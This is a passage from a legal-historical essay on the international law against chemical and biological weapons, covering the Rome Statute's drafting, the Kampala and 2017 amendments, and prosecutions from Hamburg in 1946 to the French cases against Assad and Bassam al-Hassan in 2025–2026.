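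In 2016 the European Union told the OPCW that chemical attacks were abhorrent and violated international law "anywhere and under any circumstances", even if the attacker was not a state. India, Singapore, Switzerland and other countries made similar statements. *Chemical Weapons and Non-State Actors*, which collects these statements, says the legal basis for such sweeping condemnation is "not immediately apparent", but after reviewing the treaties and the practice of UN bodies, it concludes that custom prohibits any use by a non-state actor.

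These statements are weak evidence because they came mainly from parties to the CWC, which had already accepted a ban in all circumstances. Many were also made in response to attacks in Syria and Iraq, where the older customary rule already applied because armed conflicts were under way. The most useful evidence would be a case in which a non-party used a chemical weapon in peacetime and other governments accused it of breaking a customary ban on such weapons. But a poisoning on foreign soil would also violate the host country's sovereignty, so if governments only called it illegal, it would be unclear which rule they meant.

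A peacetime ban would also need an exception for police. The CWC allows police to use tear gas against rioters, and very few governments would accept a customary rule that did not. A rule with an exception can still become custom, but its content is harder to establish from statements that condemn all use by anyone. Fortin's conclusion is plausible, particularly because no government claims a right to use nerve gas in peacetime, but it has much less independent evidence behind it than the ban on use in war.

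## 1998 to 2017: how use, and not possession, became a war crime

A rule that forbids states to use gas does not by itself make it a crime for a general to order a gas attack. In the summer of 1998, 160 states met in Rome to set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), a permanent court that could try such people, and to decide which acts it could punish. Article 8 of the Rome Statute lists the war crimes, and Schabas (2013), in *Chemical Weapons*, calls that list "complete and exhaustive". The Yugoslavia tribunal could look to custom for war crimes that its statute did not spell out, but the ICC can try only the war crimes listed in Article 8, so whether it can punish the use of gas as a war crime depends on how that article is worded.

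### The bargain in Rome

An early proposal for Article 8 of the Rome Statute named chemical and biological weapons. Another clause would have covered any weapon that causes unnecessary suffering. Some negotiators thought this clause was too broad because it might include nuclear weapons, so it was narrowed to weapons that are comprehensively banned and listed in an annex to the Statute. States have never agreed on an annex, so nobody can be prosecuted under that clause.

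Negotiators deleted the references to chemical and biological weapons at the same time. Schabas describes this as a compromise to satisfy some states without nuclear weapons, which thought it hypocritical to leave out only nuclear weapons when chemical weapons were the "poor man's" equivalent. The Oxford lawyer Dapo Akande quotes Schabas's explanation in *Can the ICC Prosecute for Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria?*, a 2013 blog post reprinted by DIPublico.

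Two much older phrases survived in the Statute, which makes it a war crime to use "poison or poisoned weapons", from the Hague Regulations, or "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and all analogous liquids, materials or devices", from the Geneva Protocol. Both crimes applied only in wars between states. During the conference, a Swedish delegate had objected that leaving the weapons clauses out of the rules for civil wars could allow the use of chemical weapons in those wars.

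On the last day, 17 July, India tried to reopen the compromise by proposing to add "weapons of mass destruction, i.e. nuclear, chemical and biological weapons" to the list, according to a United Nations press release (1998). Disarmament Diplomacy's *Conference on International Criminal Court Rejects Indian Amendment on WMD Dimension* (1998) reports that Norway moved to take no action on the proposal and that the motion passed by 114 votes to 16, with 20 abstentions. The conference adopted the Statute the same day by 120 votes to 7.

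The vote is poor evidence of what governments thought about chemical weapons, because delegates were voting only on whether to consider the amendment. They blocked an American amendment on another subject in the same way. The Chemical Weapons Convention had been in force for more than a year, so most of these states had already promised never to use such weapons. They left the words out of the Statute because of a dispute over nuclear weapons.

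### Whether "gas" includes sarin

Lawyers have argued ever since about whether the surviving phrases cover modern chemical weapons. Akande thinks they do. He says the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a court to start with the text and turn to the drafting history only to resolve an ambiguity. The gas clause repeats the Geneva Protocol, whose drafters meant it to cover chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the term "toxic chemicals", but "toxic" and "poisonous" mean much the same thing. Akande adds that it would be hard to give the clause any meaning if it did not cover chemical weapons.

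Ralf Trapp, a chemical weapons specialist, went further in 2015 and wrote that there was "no doubt" that the clauses applied to chlorine and mustard gas. Alex Whiting, a former ICC prosecution official, agreed with Trapp's conclusion but called the argument "far from straightforward" in Just Security. Whiting acknowledged that Belgium had tried to add a ban on chemical and biological weapons at the Statute's 2010 review conference, which suggests that at least some members thought the Statute did not already contain one.

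Kevin Jon Heller, another international lawyer, rejects this reading. In *Syria, Chemical Weapons, and the Incoherence of the VCLT* (Opinio Juris, 2013), he agreed with almost all of Akande's analysis but questioned how it used the Vienna Convention. In *The Rome Statute Does Not Criminalise Chemical and Biological Weapons* (Opinio Juris, 2015), he argued that the drafting history settles the matter because states tried to criminalise the use of these weapons and failed. In his view, their reasons do not matter, because all 120 states that voted for the Statute knew that the proposal had failed, and nobody can name one that thought the Statute criminalised using chemical weapons anyway.

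Heller also points out that the Vienna Convention requires courts to give a term a special meaning if the parties intended one, and that the Convention's own drafters relied heavily on negotiating records. His last, political argument is that governments outside the ICC will have less reason to trust the court if its judges read back into the Statute what states removed during negotiations. Those governments include the United States, Russia, China and India, which all have nuclear weapons, and a court that read "poison" broadly might apply the word to radiation.

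For chemical weapons, Akande has the better argument. By 1998 the Geneva phrase had been the standard legal description of gas warfare for more than seventy years, so it would be strange to keep it in a treaty meant to exclude gas warfare. A reader commenting on Heller's post asked what the gas clause covered, if not chemical weapons. Heller is right that the explicit proposal failed, but delegates who wanted to avoid singling out the poor man's weapon could leave it unnamed and still keep the old rule against using it.

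The same reasoning works against Akande on biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol covers germs in a separate phrase, "bacteriological methods of warfare", which the Rome Statute does not repeat. A toxin such as ricin is a poison in any ordinary sense, but a court would have to stretch the word to include anthrax. It could cite the Brussels conference of 1874, where "poison" had included spreading disease, though defendants would probably object that this did not give them fair warning.

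This dispute matters mainly when an army uses gas against soldiers, as Germany did at Ypres and Iraq did against Iranian troops. Heller accepts that the ICC can try anyone who intentionally attacks civilians with gas, because attacking civilians is a war crime whatever the weapon. Akande notes that the prosecutor in such a case would not have to prove that the weapon was chemical.

Akande told the OPCW in January 2016 that using chemical weapons is a war crime under custom, and that the ICC can try people for it despite the words missing from its Statute (Oxford Faculty of Law, *Professor Dapo Akande addresses the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, 2016). Even if Heller's reading of the Statute is correct, using gas could still be a crime under custom, and another court might punish it.

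### Kampala extends the gas crime to civil wars

In 1995, the Yugoslavia tribunal declared that customary international law prohibited the use of gas in civil wars. Three years later, the states negotiating the Rome Statute left that crime out. Akande (2018), in *Customary International Law and the Addition of New War Crimes*, sees this as typical of the drafters, who would rather omit some customary crimes than include any act that was not yet one.

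In June 2010 the members of the ICC met in Kampala, Uganda, to review the Statute. They added the use of poison, gas and expanding bullets to the list of crimes in non-international armed conflicts, using the same words as for international ones. The resolution described these acts as serious violations of the laws and customs of war "as reflected in customary international law". The members thus formally endorsed the main point of the 1995 *Tadić* decision on gas and added a criminal penalty, which the judges had not clearly done.

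The Kampala amendment did not end the argument about what "gas" means, because it repeated the disputed phrase. When the Czech Republic ratified the amendment in 2015, it declared that it interpreted the gas clause in line with the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to Article 8 of the Rome Statute*. Akande reads the clause the same way, but the declaration cannot show what delegates intended in 1998.

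By May 2026 the database listed 49 states that had ratified the Kampala amendment, and Ireland became the fiftieth that September. The Rome Statute has 125 parties, seven of which have given notice that they will leave. Britain, France, Canada and Japan are among the parties that have not ratified the amendment.

### Three new crimes in 2017

Belgium kept trying to add weapons to the list. With thirteen other delegations, it proposed making it a crime to use four kinds: biological and toxin weapons, anti-personnel mines, weapons that injure with fragments invisible to X-rays, and lasers designed to blind. The proposal did not include chemical weapons. Belgium argued that states and armed groups had recently used the four kinds it listed or were increasingly likely to.

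A working group of ICC members discussed the proposal at seven meetings in 2017. The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2017) records the arguments but does not name most of the governments that made them. The proposal had widespread support, but a few delegations doubted that the new crimes reflected custom. A few argued that an act should be a crime under custom before it is added to the Statute, or at least that its status under custom should be a key factor. Opponents also recalled that the drafters in Rome had considered including three of the four weapons and decided against it. Some thought that new crimes might discourage other states from joining the ICC, which was already dealing with threats of withdrawal.

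Supporters replied that the amendments arguably codified custom, though they admitted that states might disagree. They also argued that states could add a crime that was not customary, and cited recruiting children and attacking peacekeepers as crimes that had gone beyond custom in 1998. Akande finds neither example convincing. The Statute protects peacekeepers only while they are entitled to the protection of civilians, so attacking them was already a crime as an attack on civilians. Most delegations in Rome believed that custom already prohibited recruiting child soldiers, though the United States disagreed.

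Belgium had modelled its draft resolution on the Kampala one, including the reference to customary law. It removed the reference in June 2017 after several delegations objected, because states did not generally agree that the proposed crimes were "all crimes under existing customary international law". The final text, the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Resolution on amendments to article 8 of the Rome Statute* (2017), calls the acts serious violations of "the laws applicable" in armed conflict and does not mention custom.

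This silence does not imply doubt about biological weapons. The same sentence of the resolution also had to cover blinding lasers and undetectable fragments, and the objection was that not every crime on the list was customary. Akande takes no position on the other weapons but thinks few people would doubt that using biological weapons is a crime under customary law. Belgium could perhaps have kept a reference to custom for biological weapons alone, but it presented the proposals as a package and needed consensus.

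The Assembly adopted three of the four crimes by consensus on 14 December 2017. One delegation dissociated itself from the decision without blocking it. The biological crime is using weapons based on germs, other biological agents or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", which includes agents made in a laboratory. It applies in both international and civil wars.

The 2017 amendment did not add chemical weapons, so anyone prosecuting a sarin attack at the ICC still has to rely on the words about poison and gas. The omission is weak evidence either way about whether those words cover chemical weapons, because Belgium had not put chemical weapons in the package. Akande's supporters can argue that states left them out because the gas clause already covered them, and Heller's can argue that states passed up an obvious chance to end the doubt.

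### Why the crime of using mines failed

The fourth proposed crime, using anti-personnel mines, did not win enough support. A December addendum to the *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2017) notes only that the proposal would stay on the group's agenda. Amnesty International's *ASP16* attributes the failure to "very few States Parties", which could block the proposal because the group worked by consensus.

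The addendum gives no reason for separating mines from the other weapons. Some delegations had asked whether all four weapons deserved equal treatment when support for the treaties against them varied. Doubt about whether customary law banned mines was probably a difficulty too. A 1997 treaty bans using, stockpiling, producing and transferring anti-personnel mines, but many military powers have not joined it. Even Amnesty International, which argued for the new crime, could cite the Red Cross only for the view that a duty to eliminate these mines "is emerging".

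Mines are a useful comparison because a treaty bans both their use and their possession, as one does for chemical weapons. Most ICC members were willing to punish the use of mines, but that was not enough to make it a crime under the Statute, and nobody proposed punishing possession.

### What custom changes in a trial

Akande accepts that the Statute does not require the crimes it lists to be crimes under custom as well. If a state has ratified an amendment, its soldiers have been warned, and they cannot complain that the act was lawful when they committed it. It may therefore seem pointless to ask whether a crime in the Statute is also a crime under custom.

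A problem arises when the ICC gains jurisdiction after the event, either because the UN Security Council refers a country to it or because a government that has never joined accepts its jurisdiction for an earlier period. If a colonel in such a country blinds enemy soldiers with a laser in March, and in September the government accepts the ICC's jurisdiction from January onwards, the colonel could argue that using blinding lasers was not a crime for anyone in that country in March. Punishing him, he could say, would violate the principle that nobody may be convicted under a law made later. The argument would be much weaker if he had spread anthrax, because customary law already made that a crime everywhere.

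Custom also affects whether states can lawfully arrest foreign officials. Officials normally have immunity from foreign courts for official acts. Akande thinks there is a good argument that this immunity does not cover crimes under international law, a position the International Law Commission adopted in 2017. But if an act is a crime only under a treaty that the official's state has not accepted, the immunity may remain, and other states might break the law by arresting the official for the ICC.

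Akande still thinks that adding a crime without a customary basis may be worth the difficulties, partly because it is a step towards making the crime customary. The Statute provides that its list does not limit the development of other international law, but he writes that in practice anyone who argues that an act outside the list has become a customary crime faces "an uphill battle". Anyone who argued that possessing chemical weapons is a crime would face the same difficulty.

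### Whom an amendment reaches

The original crimes in Article 8 apply to every party to the Rome Statute, but under Article 121(5) an amendment that adds a crime takes effect only for the parties that accept it, one year after each accepts. If a party has not accepted the amendment, the ICC may not try the new crime when that party's nationals commit it or when anyone commits it on its territory.

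The Kampala and 2017 resolutions extended the same exemption to states that have never joined the Statute. This was meant to treat states equally, since a non-party might otherwise have been more exposed to a new crime than a party that had declined it. But the exemption for non-parties is in the resolutions' preambles, and critics point out that the Statute itself contains no such exemption. Under the Statute's ordinary rules, the ICC can try a foreigner for a crime committed on a party's territory even if the foreigner's own state never joined. In *Why the New Weapons Amendments (Should) Apply to Non-States Parties*, Heller argues that the new crimes should cover nationals of non-parties despite the preamble.

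It is also unclear whether Article 121(5) limits the ICC's jurisdiction after a Security Council referral. In 2013 Akande concluded that the ICC could try gas attacks in Syria's civil war if the Council referred the country, although Syria had accepted neither the Statute nor the Kampala amendment. He reasoned that the article protects the consent of states, and that a referral does not depend on consent. Counsel's *Chemical weapons and the ICC* agrees. By 2018 Akande was more cautious and warned against assuming too easily that the article does not apply to referrals.

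South Sudan has joined neither the CWC nor the Rome Statute, so whether the ICC could try its officers for using these weapons would depend on the weapon and the place. If its army fired sarin shells at Ugandan troops inside Uganda, the ICC could try the officers responsible under the original gas clause, at least on Akande's reading, because Uganda is a party to the Statute. If the army used anthrax there, the ICC could not try them for the new biological crime, because Uganda has not accepted the 2017 amendment. If the army used sarin against rebels at home, the ICC would need a referral or the government's consent to begin, and would then have to decide whether the Kampala amendment applied. In all three cases the army would have broken customary law.

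The biological weapons amendment first took effect in April 2020, for Luxembourg. The Dutch Treaty Database listed 27 states that had ratified it by May 2026. The United Nations' *Amendment to Article 8 of the Rome Statute* (2026) lists later acceptances by Poland on 8 July, Ireland in September and Finland on 1 December. The amendment will take effect for these three states in 2027.

| Act | In wars between states | In civil wars |
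|---|---|---|
| Using poison or gas | Original Statute, 125 parties | Kampala amendment, 50 ratifications |
| Using biological or toxin weapons | 2017 amendment, 30 ratifications | 2017 amendment, 30 ratifications |
| Using undetectable fragments | 2017 amendment, 28 ratifications | 2017 amendment, 28 ratifications |
| Using blinding lasers | 2017 amendment, 28 ratifications | 2017 amendment, 28 ratifications |
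| Developing, producing or stockpiling any of these | No crime | No crime |

Fewer than a quarter of the ICC's members have accepted the crime of using biological weapons, but that figure is a poor guide to custom. A government may delay ratifying because its parliament is busy or because it dislikes adding to the Statute piece by piece. States that join the ICC in future may also choose which of the 2017 amendments to accept. The figure shows how widely the ICC has jurisdiction over the crime, while custom already forbids all states to use biological weapons, including those that have not joined the ICC.

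### No clause on possession

Every weapons crime in Article 8 consists of employing a weapon. For the 2017 crimes, a prosecutor must also prove that the act took place in an armed conflict and was associated with it. Someone who fills anthrax bombs in peacetime and stores them meets neither requirement. Belgium's draft on biological weapons at one stage mentioned "equipment or means of delivery", much as the Biological Weapons Convention does, but it would have criminalized only employing them. Belgium removed the words because they caused confusion.

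A person who makes or supplies a weapon can be guilty as an accomplice if someone else uses it, and courts have convicted suppliers on that basis. The crime is still the attack, so the ICC cannot try the maker or supplier unless an attack takes place.

The omission of possession from Article 8 does not prove that custom allows it. States wrote Article 8 as a list of war crimes, and keeping a stockpile in peacetime does not fit naturally on such a list, just as it did not fit in the Red Cross study. But the omission means that the law backs the ban on use more strongly, because an official may face international prosecution for ordering a gas attack but not for acquiring the gas.

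International law leaves the punishment of possession mostly to national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to criminalize the acts the treaty forbids, both for people on its territory and for its nationals elsewhere. Germany can therefore imprison a chemist who makes sarin there. This works less well when the government is the offender, because it is unlikely to prosecute its own weapons scientists.

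### The Harvard Sussex draft

In the late 1990s the Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological weapons at the two universities, drafted a treaty to close this gap. The draft would have made it an international crime for anyone, including a government official, to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or use these weapons. Like existing treaties on hijacking and torture, the draft would have required member states to prosecute or extradite any suspect found on their territory, regardless of the suspect's nationality or where the crime took place.

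The drafters explained why existing treaties were not enough. Neither weapons convention provides for extradition, or for trying offenders regardless of where they committed the offence. The Rome Statute covers only use in war. A 1998 convention on terrorist bombings covers biological and chemical attacks, but it excludes armed forces on official duty and would not apply to a leader who gassed people in his own country.

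A crime of possession was harder to write than a crime of use. Experts who discussed the draft suggested borrowing the definition in the Biological Weapons Convention so that the crime would keep up with science. One of them replied that the convention's parties refine that definition at their review conferences, so it may be too vague for criminal law. A second participant agreed and also raised the difficulty of treating nuclear weapons differently, which had divided the delegates in Rome.

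A more basic problem with criminalizing possession was that both conventions define the weapons by their purpose. A foreign court trying the head of a military laboratory would have had to decide whether the work was defensive, probably without access to the laboratory or its records. After an attack, prosecutors at least have victims and a site to examine.

The draft never became a treaty. It would have bound only the states that joined, but those states could have arrested a weapons scientist from a non-party who travelled to their territory. By Akande's reasoning, the scientist might have claimed immunity as an official, and that claim would have been strongest if customary law did not already make possession a crime.

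## Who has been prosecuted, from 1946 to 2026

Very few people have stood trial for chemical or biological warfare, and the trials have almost always come after the government responsible had lost a war or fallen from power. No international court has convicted anyone of using gas as a weapon. The convictions come from military courts, an Iraqi tribunal and ordinary national courts, and some did not depend on the ban on gas.

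### Hamburg and Khabarovsk

The earliest case concerned mass murder in the camps, not gas warfare. In March 1946, a British military court in Hamburg tried Bruno Tesch, whose firm sold the cyanide pesticide Zyklon B, along with his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and a technician, Joachim Drosihn. The SS had used Zyklon B to kill prisoners at Auschwitz and other camps. Prosecutors charged the three men with violating the laws and usages of war by supplying the gas, knowing it would be used to kill Allied nationals.

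Zyklon B had a lawful use against lice, so the case depended on what the defendants knew about how the buyer would use it. The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, and the British hanged them in May 1946. It acquitted Drosihn, who had no say over the sales. The judgment adds little to the customary ban on gas, since murdering prisoners is a war crime by any method. But it showed that a businessman can commit a war crime by selling an ordinary product to a buyer who he knows will kill with it.

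In December 1949 a Soviet military tribunal at Khabarovsk tried twelve Japanese servicemen, including General Otozo Yamada, the former commander in Manchuria. Several had worked for Unit 731, which bred plague and other diseases, tested them on prisoners and spread them in China. Prosecutors charged them with manufacturing and using bacteriological weapons, under a 1943 Soviet decree on atrocities against civilians and prisoners. The tribunal convicted all twelve and sentenced them to two to 25 years in labour camps.

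Khabarovsk is a poor precedent for a crime of possession, even though the charge included manufacture. The prosecutors treated manufacture as part of a campaign that had already killed people, and other governments did not take up the idea of charging it. Western governments dismissed the trial as propaganda. The United States had shielded the unit's founder, Shiro Ishii, from prosecution in return for his data, and the Allied tribunal in Tokyo tried nobody for germ warfare. Japan had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, so a germ warfare case in Tokyo could have tested whether customary law already prohibited a non-party from using germs.

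### The Iraqi tribunal

The next important trials came more than half a century later. After the American-led invasion of 2003, a special tribunal in Baghdad could try Iraqis for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes committed since 1968. Its main defendant in the gas cases was Ali Hassan al-Majid, known as "Chemical Ali", who had run the ruling party in northern Iraq when the army gassed Kurdish towns and villages.

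In June 2007 the tribunal sentenced al-Majid to death for genocide and other crimes in the Anfal campaign against the Kurds. It later convicted him over the Halabja attack, and Iraq hanged him on 25 January 2010 (European Court of Human Rights, *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands*, 2010). Saddam Hussein also faced a charge over Halabja, but Iraq hanged him for another crime in December 2006, before that trial began.

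These judgments are better evidence of the law on mass killing than of the law on gas. Al-Majid would still have been guilty of genocide if his forces had used only guns. The tribunal never held a trial over the gassing of Iranian soldiers, which would have tested the weapons ban better because killing soldiers in war is otherwise lawful. A Dutch criminal court considered gas attacks on Iran instead, in the trial of a chemicals dealer.

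### Frans van Anraat's sales to Iraq

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, bought more than 1,100 tonnes of thiodiglycol in the United States and Japan between 1984 and 1988 and sold it to Iraq through companies in several countries. Iraq needed this industrial chemical to make mustard gas and had no other supplier after 1984.

Dutch prosecutors charged him with aiding genocide against the Kurds or, failing that, with aiding war crimes against them. A second charge concerned war crimes in gas attacks on Iran. The Dutch War Crimes Act made it an offence to violate "the laws and customs of war" and gave Dutch courts jurisdiction wherever the crime was committed. The Criminal Code extended liability to anyone who deliberately provided the means for an offence.

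Genocide requires an intention to destroy a group as such. The genocide charge against van Anraat failed in December 2005 because the district court in The Hague found no proof that he knew his chemicals would be used to destroy the Kurdish population, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*. The court noted that he had sent the materials before Iraq used them in the mass attack on Kurdish villagers, the Taipei Times (2005) reported.

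In May 2007 the appeal court also acquitted him of aiding genocide, though on significantly different grounds, as the journal article *Genocide v. war crimes in the Van Anraat appeal* points out. Opinio Juris' *Dutch Court Concludes Anfal Campaign Wasn't Genocide* (2007) took the ruling to mean that the campaign itself had not been genocide. If that reading is right, the Iraqi tribunal disagreed a month later when it convicted al-Majid.

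For the war crimes charges, the prosecution had to prove much less about van Anraat's state of mind. The evidence showed that he knew Iraq could and would use the resulting weapons against its enemies. He did not have to share Iraq's aims to be guilty, and the appeal judges assumed that he had acted purely for profit. A dealer can therefore be an accessory to gas warfare without knowing whom his customer wants to destroy or why.

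The presiding judge in 2005, Roel van Rossum, rejected outright the argument that Iraq would have carried out the attacks without van Anraat, according to Dawn's *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq*. The appeal court found that van Anraat had supplied at least 38 per cent of Iraq's thiodiglycol from 1980 to 1988, and that from 1985 Iraq had depended on him completely for new supplies of the chemical. These findings were enough to link him to mustard gas attacks in 1987 and 1988, although nobody could trace a particular shell to a particular shipment.

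The district court sentenced Van Anraat to 15 years, the most that Dutch law allowed for helping with a single crime punishable by life imprisonment. The appeal court reasoned that he had helped with several such crimes, which raised the maximum to 20 years, and gave him 17, although the prosecution had asked for 15. In 2009 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction but took off six months because the proceedings had lasted so long, according to JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009). A court later ordered him to pay the state 540,000 euros in illegal profits, according to *Dutch businessman Van Anraat has to pay back illegally obtained profits*, by his victims' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira.

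### Was mustard gas already a crime?

Van Anraat also argued that the phrase "laws and customs of war" was too vague to convict anyone under. He said the Geneva Protocol had lost its force after Hiroshima and the use of napalm in Vietnam, so he could not have known in the 1980s that his business was illegal. When the Dutch courts disagreed, he complained to the European Court of Human Rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids punishing an act that was not a crime under national or international law when it was committed.

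The European Court of Human Rights therefore had to decide what the law had been during the Iran-Iraq War. It applied the conditions from *North Sea Continental Shelf* and found that the Protocol's ban could serve as a general rule. As evidence of state practice and legal belief, it cited states' withdrawals of their reservations since 1972, governments' orders to their own forces, and the UN's repeated condemnations of gas attacks during the war. It concluded that customary law already prohibited using mustard gas in international conflicts when van Anraat was selling to Iraq, and unanimously rejected his complaint in July 2010.

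This is the most useful judgment in the series as evidence of the customary ban on use, because an international court worked through the evidence and dated the rule to before the Chemical Weapons Convention. But Iraq, Iran and the Netherlands were all parties to the Protocol, so the judges could have reached the same result without custom. In the Dutch proceedings, the Supreme Court's own legal adviser had thought the treaties were sufficient and that relying on general international law was a mistake. The Strasbourg judges also counted ratifications of the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence of what states believed about gas, which is a doubtful inference.

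They were more careful about attacks inside Iraq. They accepted the Dutch finding that the Kurdish border areas were part of the war with Iran, and cited the *Tadić* decision only to cover the possibility that the fighting there was a civil war.

Van Anraat was guilty only as an accessory to Iraq's attacks, so the judgment does not make selling the ingredients of mustard gas an international crime in itself. Similarly, in August 1988 the Security Council condemned the use of gas as a violation of international obligations, but only called on states to keep strict control of chemical exports.

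### The French warrant for Bashar al-Assad

On 21 August 2013 sarin killed more than 1,000 people, by American estimates, in Eastern Ghouta, outside Damascus. Syria was not a party to the Rome Statute and the Security Council never referred the country to the ICC, so survivors and their supporters turned to national prosecutors, filing complaints in Germany in 2020 and in France and Sweden in 2021.

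The French case began with a French-Syrian woman who said that she and her family had been the target of two chemical attacks that August. Her nationality gave French courts jurisdiction. In November 2023 investigating judges issued warrants for President Bashar al-Assad, his brother Maher, and Generals Bassam al-Hassan and Ghassan Abbas. The charge against Assad was complicity in crimes against humanity and war crimes.

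France's anti-terrorism prosecutor asked the Paris appeal court to rule on the warrant for Assad, because customary law protects sitting heads of state from foreign courts. In June 2024 the appeal judges upheld the warrant. They held that gassing one's own population cannot be a normal function of a head of state, and that it is prohibited by a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart. They added that Syria would never prosecute its president and that no international court could.

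The Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, annulled the warrant on 25 July 2025. Its reasoning depends on the difference between personal and functional immunity. Personal immunity covers everything a head of state, head of government or foreign minister does, officially or privately, but only while in office. Functional immunity covers the official acts of any state official and continues after the official leaves office.

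The Court of Cassation's *Ruling of 25 July 2025* (2025) explains that personal immunity covers private as well as official acts, so it did not matter whether gassing civilians counted as an official act. It also did not matter that France no longer recognised Assad, because if immunity depended on recognition, any government could expose a foreign leader to prosecution by withdrawing it. The judges added that the Chemical Weapons Convention contains no provision on immunity, and that the Security Council's 2013 demand for accountability in Syria did not affect his immunity.

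The argument about peremptory norms was the most ambitious. The court did not dispute that such a norm bans chemical attacks, but it answered that the ban determines whether an attack is lawful, not which courts may try the person who ordered it, which depends on the rules of immunity. A customary ban can therefore bind every state even when a foreign judge cannot act against the man most responsible for breaking it.

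The court said that immunity does not mean impunity, because a leader can still be tried at home, before an international court or after leaving office. Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *French Court Rules* calls this disingenuous, since none of those options was open while Assad remained in power. Opinio Juris' *The French Court of Cassation Endorses Head of State Absolute Personal Immunity* (2025) criticizes the court for ignoring evidence from the Second World War. The reporting judge had excluded that period before saying that no foreign supreme court had recognised an exception to immunity. Both criticisms have merit, but neither cites many recent cases of national courts trying a foreign leader still in office.

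Assad had been out of power for seven months when the court ruled. The court judged the 2023 warrant by the facts on the day it was issued, but said its decision did not affect later warrants. Investigating judges signed a new one four days later, according to *Assad targeted by new French arrest warrant*. Assad was living in Russia by then.

### Officials, bankers and a general in custody

On the same day, the court also decided the case of a former governor of Syria's central bank, who claimed functional immunity. It held that officials cannot rely on this immunity when prosecuted for genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). That matches the International Law Commission's position, but the French judges looked only at practice in Europe, so their ruling is weaker evidence of a general custom than it may appear.

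According to the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre, the banker is being prosecuted for helping to support the manufacture of chemical weapons. His is closer to a possession case than any other in this group. But he is charged with crimes against humanity and war crimes, so prosecutors have to connect the money to attacks on people.

The second ruling also matters for General al-Hassan, who never had personal immunity because his post was head of the security and military office at the presidential palace. Lebanese officers arrested him north of Beirut in November 2026, and Lebanon handed him over to France on 2 December, according to ABC News' *Former Assad aide held in France over chemical attack* (2026). Israel National News' *France charges former top Assad adviser with war crimes over chemical attacks* (2026) reports that he had acted as the link between the palace and the research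 centre that ran the chemical weapons programme.

On 3 December France placed the former Syrian general Bassam al-Hassan under formal investigation for complicity in war crimes and crimes against humanity. Many English-language reports said that prosecutors had charged him. Euronews' *L'ex-général syrien Bassam al-Hassan mis en examen en France* (2026) uses the French term *mis en examen*, which describes an earlier stage than a charge does in most English-speaking countries. It means that an investigating judge has found serious evidence against a suspect and will later decide whether to send the case to trial. Assad's government always denied using chemical weapons.

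Syria's new authorities have also begun to try officials of the old government. On 11 August 2026 a criminal court in Damascus sentenced Assad to death in his absence. The convictions included premeditated murder, torture, arbitrary arrest and crimes against humanity, according to Arab News' *Does Syria’s death sentence for Bashar Assad bring justice any closer?* (2026), which does not mention chemical weapons among them. In *A Verdict with No Public Record*, Abdulghany (2026) objected in November that the court had still not published its reasons. Without them, the verdict cannot show how Syrian judges understand the ban on gas. The same court was hearing a case against two more former senior officials on 1 December.

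### Why the trials wait for defeat

Prosecutors need a suspect in custody, and a government that has gassed people rarely hands over its own officials or files. After such a government is defeated, its archives open and its generals flee abroad. In France, at least, the law also delays cases against heads of state. The first French warrant for Assad failed, and the second became possible only because he had lost power. The winners then choose whom to try. The Soviet Union imprisoned Yamada, while the United States protected Ishii from prosecution.

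No defendant's government claimed a legal right to gas civilians, and van Anraat, who argued that the ban had lapsed, lost at every level. The small number of trials therefore does not show that states doubt the ban on use. But the trials support the ban less than their fame suggests, because most convictions concerned the murder of civilians or prisoners, which would have been criminal with any weapon.

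### Possession before national courts

People have gone to prison for making or keeping these weapons even when no attack took place, but under national laws like those that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. The Biological Weapons Convention also requires its parties to prohibit and prevent the acts it covers. In 2020, for example, a court in Düsseldorf sentenced a Tunisian man to ten years in prison after he made ricin in a flat in Cologne. Prosecutors relied on a German statute that required neither a victim nor a war.

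*Bond v. United States* (2014) shows how such an offence works and where it is hard to apply. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her closest friend pregnant. She stole an arsenic compound from her employer, bought another toxic chemical online, and over several months spread them on the friend's car door, letterbox and doorknob. The friend once got a slight burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water.

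Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon, under the statute Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the CWC. Like the treaty, the statute defines a chemical weapon by its holder's purpose. Bond's chemicals were toxic and she meant to hurt someone, so on a literal reading she was guilty. She pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal, and was sentenced to six years in prison.

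The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction, but the justices disagreed about why. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, held that Congress had not clearly intended to turn a local assault into a chemical weapons case. He warned that the government's reading would make the statute cover the detergent under a kitchen sink. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the statute plainly covered Bond's conduct, but would have held that Congress had no power to apply it to her.

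Scalia read the words more accurately, but Roberts better understood what the treaty was for. A definition based on purpose works well enough when inspectors apply it to a government's factories, but it is so broad that a criminal court can treat a jealous neighbour as a possessor of chemical weapons. American judges solved this problem by relying on the US Constitution's division of power between the federal government and the states. A foreign court trying a possession case under customary law would have no such rule to apply.

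States also have trouble using national possession offences to prosecute the people who run state arsenals. The CWC does not require its parties to extend those offences to a foreign official who oversees a sarin plant in a non-party state. If that official later travelled to Paris, functional immunity would probably still apply, because the French court removed it only for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes.

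## Enforcing the use ban since 2013: Syria, Ukraine and Sudan

When rockets carrying sarin hit Eastern Ghouta on 21 August 2013, Syria was not a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention. It had joined the Geneva Protocol in 1968, but the Protocol bans the use of gas only "in war" between its parties, and Syria was fighting rebels at home. The claim that the attack was illegal therefore depended mainly on customary law.

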